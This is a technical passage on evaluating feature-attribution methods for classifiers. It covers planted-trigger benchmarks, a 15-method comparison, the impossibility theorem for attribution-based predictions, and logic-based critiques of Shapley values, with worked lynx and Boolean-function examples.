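The gap between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax spreading probability more evenly when there are more classes. That can't be the whole reason, because adding 97 unlikely objects to the lynx classifier hardly changed its probabilities. The cancellation that Eriksson and colleagues suggested for the bird pictures may explain it better. With hundreds of rival classes, the maps subtracted from the class's own map largely cancel each other,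 and the result resembles the logit map. The three collections also differ in picture size and content, so the number of classes may not be responsible at all.

Yang and colleagues also tested the weighted contrast. It did about as well as their preferred targets when used with integrated gradients and its variants, but worse with plain gradients. For Grad-CAM, they report worse results in their discussion but call the results competitive in their summary.

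Overall, gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while path methods did best on road signs and were the most consistent. Grad-CAM generally did worse because its map is too coarse for a small trigger. More visible triggers were no easier to find, which counts against the idea that these maps simply follow whatever stands out. The comparison left out LIME, SHAP, occlusion, LRP and DeepLIFT.

### Fifteen methods on ordinary networks

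Kavak and Wachinger also made a broad comparison that uses no planted features. It covers 15 methods, nine measures, three collections of photographs (ImageNet, pets and flowers) and two standard networks, a ResNet-50 and an image transformer. All the methods explained the logit of the correct class. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Deletion (low is better) | Insertion (high is better) | Faithfulness correlation (high is better) | Top pixel on the object (high is better) | Similarity between classes (low is better) |
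|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation* | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Guided Grad-CAM* | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Input × gradient | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Expected gradients | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

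\* ResNet-50 only, so the scores are not directly comparable with the others.

Of the 15 methods, Guided Grad-CAM was the best at placing its top-ranked pixel on the object, but its attributions did not correlate with the effect of changing the pixels. Selecting a method by how well its maps located objects would therefore have meant choosing one of the least faithful.

The best method, which averages integrated gradients over 16 random-noise baselines, ranked first on seven of the nine measures. Kavak and Wachinger compared it with a version that used the same amount of computation to average over 16 different paths from one noise baseline. Each effect size below is the average difference between the two versions on the same picture, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Positive numbers mean that using 16 baselines did better.

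| Measure on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Insertion | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Top pixel on the object | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Similarity between classes | 1.89 | 1.25 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Averaging over baselines made the maps much more specific to the class but improved deletion only slightly, and the differences in locating the object were too small to detect. Across all the collections and networks, averaging did significantly better in 40 of 48 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

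The winning method's large lead over the black baseline may be partly due to the tests, which replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training pictures. That colour is close to mid-grey, and the noise baselines also average to mid-grey. As in Cai and colleagues' retraining test, the winning method and the test represent missing input in similar ways. Even the winner's faithfulness correlation was only 0.21.

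The similarity measure has a weakness specific to logits. In the version of the lynx classifier that adds 10 · snow to every logit, the attributions for fur, tufts and snow are 3, 1 and 10 for lynx and 3, −1 and 10 for cougar. The two maps look almost identical because of snow, which has no effect on the predictions. Centring the logits first would remove this problem.

### From built cases to ordinary models

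Methods that do well in these tests do not reliably do well elsewhere. Gradient methods were among the best at finding planted triggers, but on Kavak and Wachinger's ordinary networks, the absolute gradient had the worst deletion score of all 15 methods. Guided backpropagation did almost perfectly on DiFull and highlighted the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, but on ordinary photographs it gave nearly the same map for every class.

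Planted features are also unusually easy to attribute. A trigger or watermark is often the only evidence for its class, and it determines the prediction by itself. In a natural photograph, fur, tufts, a short tail and a snowy background may all support the lynx class, and some of them may be interchangeable. A method that finds a single decisive mark may still divide the credit badly among several weaker features.

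Failures are more informative than successes, provided their cause also exists in the ordinary model. SHAP has trouble with small watermarks, which is a good reason to doubt that it would reveal a faint hospital tag. But Grad-CAM's error on DiFull is only weak evidence about how it behaves on a ResNet whose connections are intact.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. The developer plants a known feature in the data, trains a model that has to use it, and checks whether the chosen method highlights it. Training a second model for which the feature is useless would also be sensible, since a method that highlights the feature in both models doesn't show which one uses it. The planted feature should resemble the one the developer suspects the real model uses, because Zhou and colleagues' results varied with the kind of alteration. A method that finds a watermark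 may still miss a change in colour.

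## What can be inferred from an attribution about changed inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a feature's attribution to predict how changing that feature would affect a model's output can be no better than guessing. People often make such predictions. They expect that changing a lynx's ear tufts would lower the "lynx" score if the tufts have a large positive attribution, and that changing the snow would make no difference if its attribution is zero. The paper discusses a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

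The attribution-based prediction for changed inputs is correct for the lynx logit because that logit is linear, so it changes at the same rate everywhere. The prediction can be wrong when the score is nonlinear between the baseline and the input.

### Same attribution, different behaviour

Suppose a score depends only on tuft length t, with t = 1 in the photograph and t = 0 at the baseline. Here are four possible scores:

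| Score | At t = 0 | At t = 1 | Attribution | Effect of slightly longer tufts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| min(2t, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |
| min(3t, 2 − t) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| max(t, 1 − t) | 1 | 1 | 0 | rises |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at the photograph minus the score at the baseline. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT therefore all give the attributions in the table. The first three scores have the same attribution but respond differently to longer tufts. The first and last scores respond identically near the photograph, but the first has an attribution of 1 and the last has an attribution of 0.

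Explaining the probability instead of the score doesn't show what longer tufts would do either. If the score is the lynx logit minus the cougar logit in a two-class classifier, the lynx probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.731 at the photograph with each of the first three scores. The attribution is therefore 0.231 in all three cases, but longer tufts would still raise the probability, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the score.

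The attribution does correctly predict what happens if the tufts disappear completely, since it measures that comparison. With several features, even this prediction can fail. For the earlier function min(x_1 + x_2, 1), both features got credit, but removing either one alone left the output unchanged.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen to any feature of any input, given these premises:

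- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does near the input, the class must contain models that do the same there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU units meet this condition.

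Suppose a user decides from the attribution alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Whatever rule the user follows, its guaranteed success rates on rising and falling scores add up to at most one, a total that tossing a coin already achieves by guaranteeing 0.5 for each. If the rule is right with a probability of at least 0.8 on every rising score, there is a falling score on which it is right with a probability of at most 0.2.

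The proof works like the table. It fixes the score's behaviour near the input, attaches a straight line outside that neighbourhood, and tilts the line until the score at the baseline produces the desired attribution. Applying this to one score that rises near the input and one that falls there gives two models with identical attributions, so no rule based on the attributions can tell them apart. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the other features can each have their own function.

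This worst-case result shows that the attribution alone can't justify the inference, but trained networks might rarely curve in the ways it requires. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages over a very simple family of models, such as f(x) = ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the feature averages zero over the baseline, a condition missing from the statement. With such a baseline, and an average x² of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 per cent of the time. This rate depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline at 0.9, the signs would differ less than 1 per cent of the time.

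### Which methods escape

The theorem covers integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave the proof to future work. The theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for the plain gradient when changes are sufficiently small, but the gradient has no such guarantee for larger changes. The theorem doesn't apply to SmoothGrad or LIME because they don't satisfy its premises, but that doesn't make them reliable.

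Bilodeau and colleagues tested all five methods on small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image collections. They raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, then checked whether the attribution predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

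On images, all five methods performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each test changed a single pixel, which may hardly affect an image classifier's output. The tabular results matter more, since few people want to know the effect of one pixel, while someone refused a loan may well ask how a slightly higher income would change the decision.

The recommended alternative is to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. An applicant with one particular change in mind needs only one run, but a question that covers many combinations can require many. One such question is whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect this effect over 90 per cent of the time, assuming a limit on how steeply the model's output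 can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Scores for features that can't change the class

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé criticize Shapley values on different grounds. They construct small classifiers with exactly computable Shapley values, in which a feature that can't change the predicted class outranks one that can.

The lynx classifier is an example if we look only at the predicted class. It predicts lynx whenever there are tufts. Without tufts, its logits tie, and we assume it breaks the tie by choosing cougar if there is fur and keyboard if there isn't. The tufts in our photograph therefore guarantee the prediction "lynx", with or without fur.

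We now explain the class number, with keyboard numbered 0, lynx 3 and cougar 4, and treat all four inputs as equally likely. The average class number is 2.5 if nothing is known, 3 if only the tufts are known, 3.5 if only the fur is known, and 3 if both are known.

- Tufts change the average by 0.5 if they come first and by −0.5 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.
- Fur changes it by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

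The feature that decides the class has zero attribution, and the other feature has all of it. This example has the same structure as a two-feature regression tree in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), where the scores are 0 and 0.25.

The result depends on how the classes are numbered. If keyboard is 0, cougar is 1 and lynx is 2, tufts get 0.625 and fur gets 0.125. An average of class numbers is meaningless when the classes have no natural order, so the first pair of scores wasn't a sensible explanation either.

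Létoffé and colleagues propose explaining agreement with the predicted class instead. The target is 1 for inputs that get the same class as the original and 0 for all others. For the photograph, tufts now get 0.5 and fur gets 0, whatever numbers the classes have. Across 112 inputs to six small decision trees with more than two classes, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one 43 times with the usual target and never with the agreement target. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes this change as a workaround for some of the limitations.

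People who use a softmax classifier normally choose a logit or a probability to explain, so the numbering problem doesn't affect them. The earlier Shapley values for the lynx probability correctly rank tufts above fur.

### A counterexample with two classes

The criticism is more serious when there are two classes. Renumbering them only multiplies every score by the same amount, and the agreement target is either the original classifier or its opposite.

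In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use a decision tree with four on-off features. The tree returns class 1 if x_1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and class 0 otherwise. The input to explain has all four features at 0, so its class is 0. As long as x_2, x_3 and x_4 stay at 0, the class is 0 whatever x_1 is. Changing any one of those three on its own changes the class to 1.

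The calculation for x_1 groups the sets of other features by size:

| Other features already known | Number of sets | Average class before x_1 is known | Average class afterwards | Weight per set | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/64 |
| One | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 4/64 |
| Two | 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 4/64 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The Shapley value of x_1 is 11/64, or 0.172, and that of each other feature is −0.120. With the agreement target, the signs flip, giving −0.172 and 0.120. In both cases, x_1 has the largest absolute score, even though changing it alone can't change the class.

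Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common this is across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features. In 62 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and the problem occurred for only 10 per cent of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 0.16 per cent. So the claim in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) that Shapley values "will necessarily yield provably misleading information" is too strong. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges another possible objection, that the counterexamples should come from complex, practical classifiers.

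Attributions can also mislead when the output is numerical, such as a logit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a function that equals x_1 when x_1 is at least 0.5 and depends only on x_2 otherwise. Near the input (1, 1), the output rises one for one with x_1 and does not change with x_2. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for x_1 and 0.5 for x_2, because they average over inputs far from (1, 1). The impossibility theorem describes the same failure. The paper also constructs a continuous function with the same Shapley values.

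### Features that guarantee the class

The logic-based alternative is to find a set of features whose current values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Marques-Silva and colleagues call this an abductive explanation. For the lynx it is {tufts}, and for the four-feature example it is {x_2, x_3, x_4}. A prediction can have several such sets, possibly of different sizes. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of them.

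If a feature is irrelevant, changing it alone can never change the class. This can also be true of a relevant feature. When either of two features is enough for a prediction, both are relevant, but changing just one has no effect. An irrelevant feature can also matter once another feature changes. In the four-feature example, setting x_2 to 1 changes the class to 1, and then setting the irrelevant feature x_1 to 1 changes it back. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore overstate the point when they call such a feature "absolutely unimportant for the prediction".

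The guarantee also concerns only the winning class. Fur is irrelevant to the prediction "lynx", but removing it still lowers the lynx probability.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps Shapley values but changes the score they divide among the features. In the 2026 overview's version, a set of features scores 1 if fixing their values guarantees the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets a Shapley value of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, x_1 gets 0 and the other three features get a third each.

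For some Boolean circuits, a fast algorithm exists for ordinary Shapley scores, but computing the new scores is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. Finding a single guaranteeing set is fast for several simple kinds of model. For complex models, the researchers check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which weakens it considerably. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has exactly the same blood pressure as the patient, then blood pressure alone "guarantees" the diagnosis, because the sample contains no other patient to test it against.

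### A comparison on network attacks

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared the two approaches on classifiers that detect attacks on mobile networks. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees, so the researchers could use TreeSHAP and a logic-based tool called VoTE-XAI. They explained 268 correct alerts from three datasets:

| Dataset | Features available | Features with positive SHAP values | Features in one VoTE-XAI explanation |
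|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The logic-based explanations were shorter, though the comparison favours them because it counts every positive SHAP value, however small. VoTE-XAI was also faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per explanation compared with 0.03 for SHAP. Finding every minimal explanation took up to 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD. On MSA, which has 478 features, it took about 17 hours on average for a single class of attack.

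VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations included all of SHAP's top-ranked features, but also features that SHAP scored near zero. For one kind of scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92 per cent of the minimal explanations but had an average SHAP value of about zero. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that SHAP misses useful signs of an attack.

Another explanation is that SHAP compares a feature's value with its average, while a guarantee has to cover the worst case. Suppose an alarm sounds when a + b is above 0, and both features can be negative. For one alert, a is 3 and b is 0. If b is 0 in 99 per cent of traffic and −5 in the rest, the SHAP value of b for a + b is only 0.05. But a = 3 alone doesn't guarantee the alarm, because b could have been −5. The logic-based explanation therefore has to include b, and both methods' results are correct.

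### Whether Shapley values answer a different question

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the critics are testing them on the wrong question. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani themselves distinguish between how much each feature influences the output and which features justify it. If Shapley values are meant to measure influence, a low score for a feature in a guaranteeing set is not an error, just as the small score for b is not.

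The four-feature example supports this reply. Class 1 contains 3/16 of all inputs, but 3/8 of those with x_1 = 0. A positive Shapley value correctly reflects that x_1 = 0 makes class 1 more likely on average, even though the classifier assigns this input to another class. The reply doesn't justify the scores for numbered classes, because an average of arbitrary class numbers has no useful meaning.

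It also doesn't make the forecast correct, because someone who sees that x_1 has the largest score and changes it will find that the class stays the same. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that use SHAP. That is reasonable for publications that treat a score near zero as proof of no effect, as the clinical-trial study did. Publications that report only average contributions, and name the target and background data, don't contain that error.
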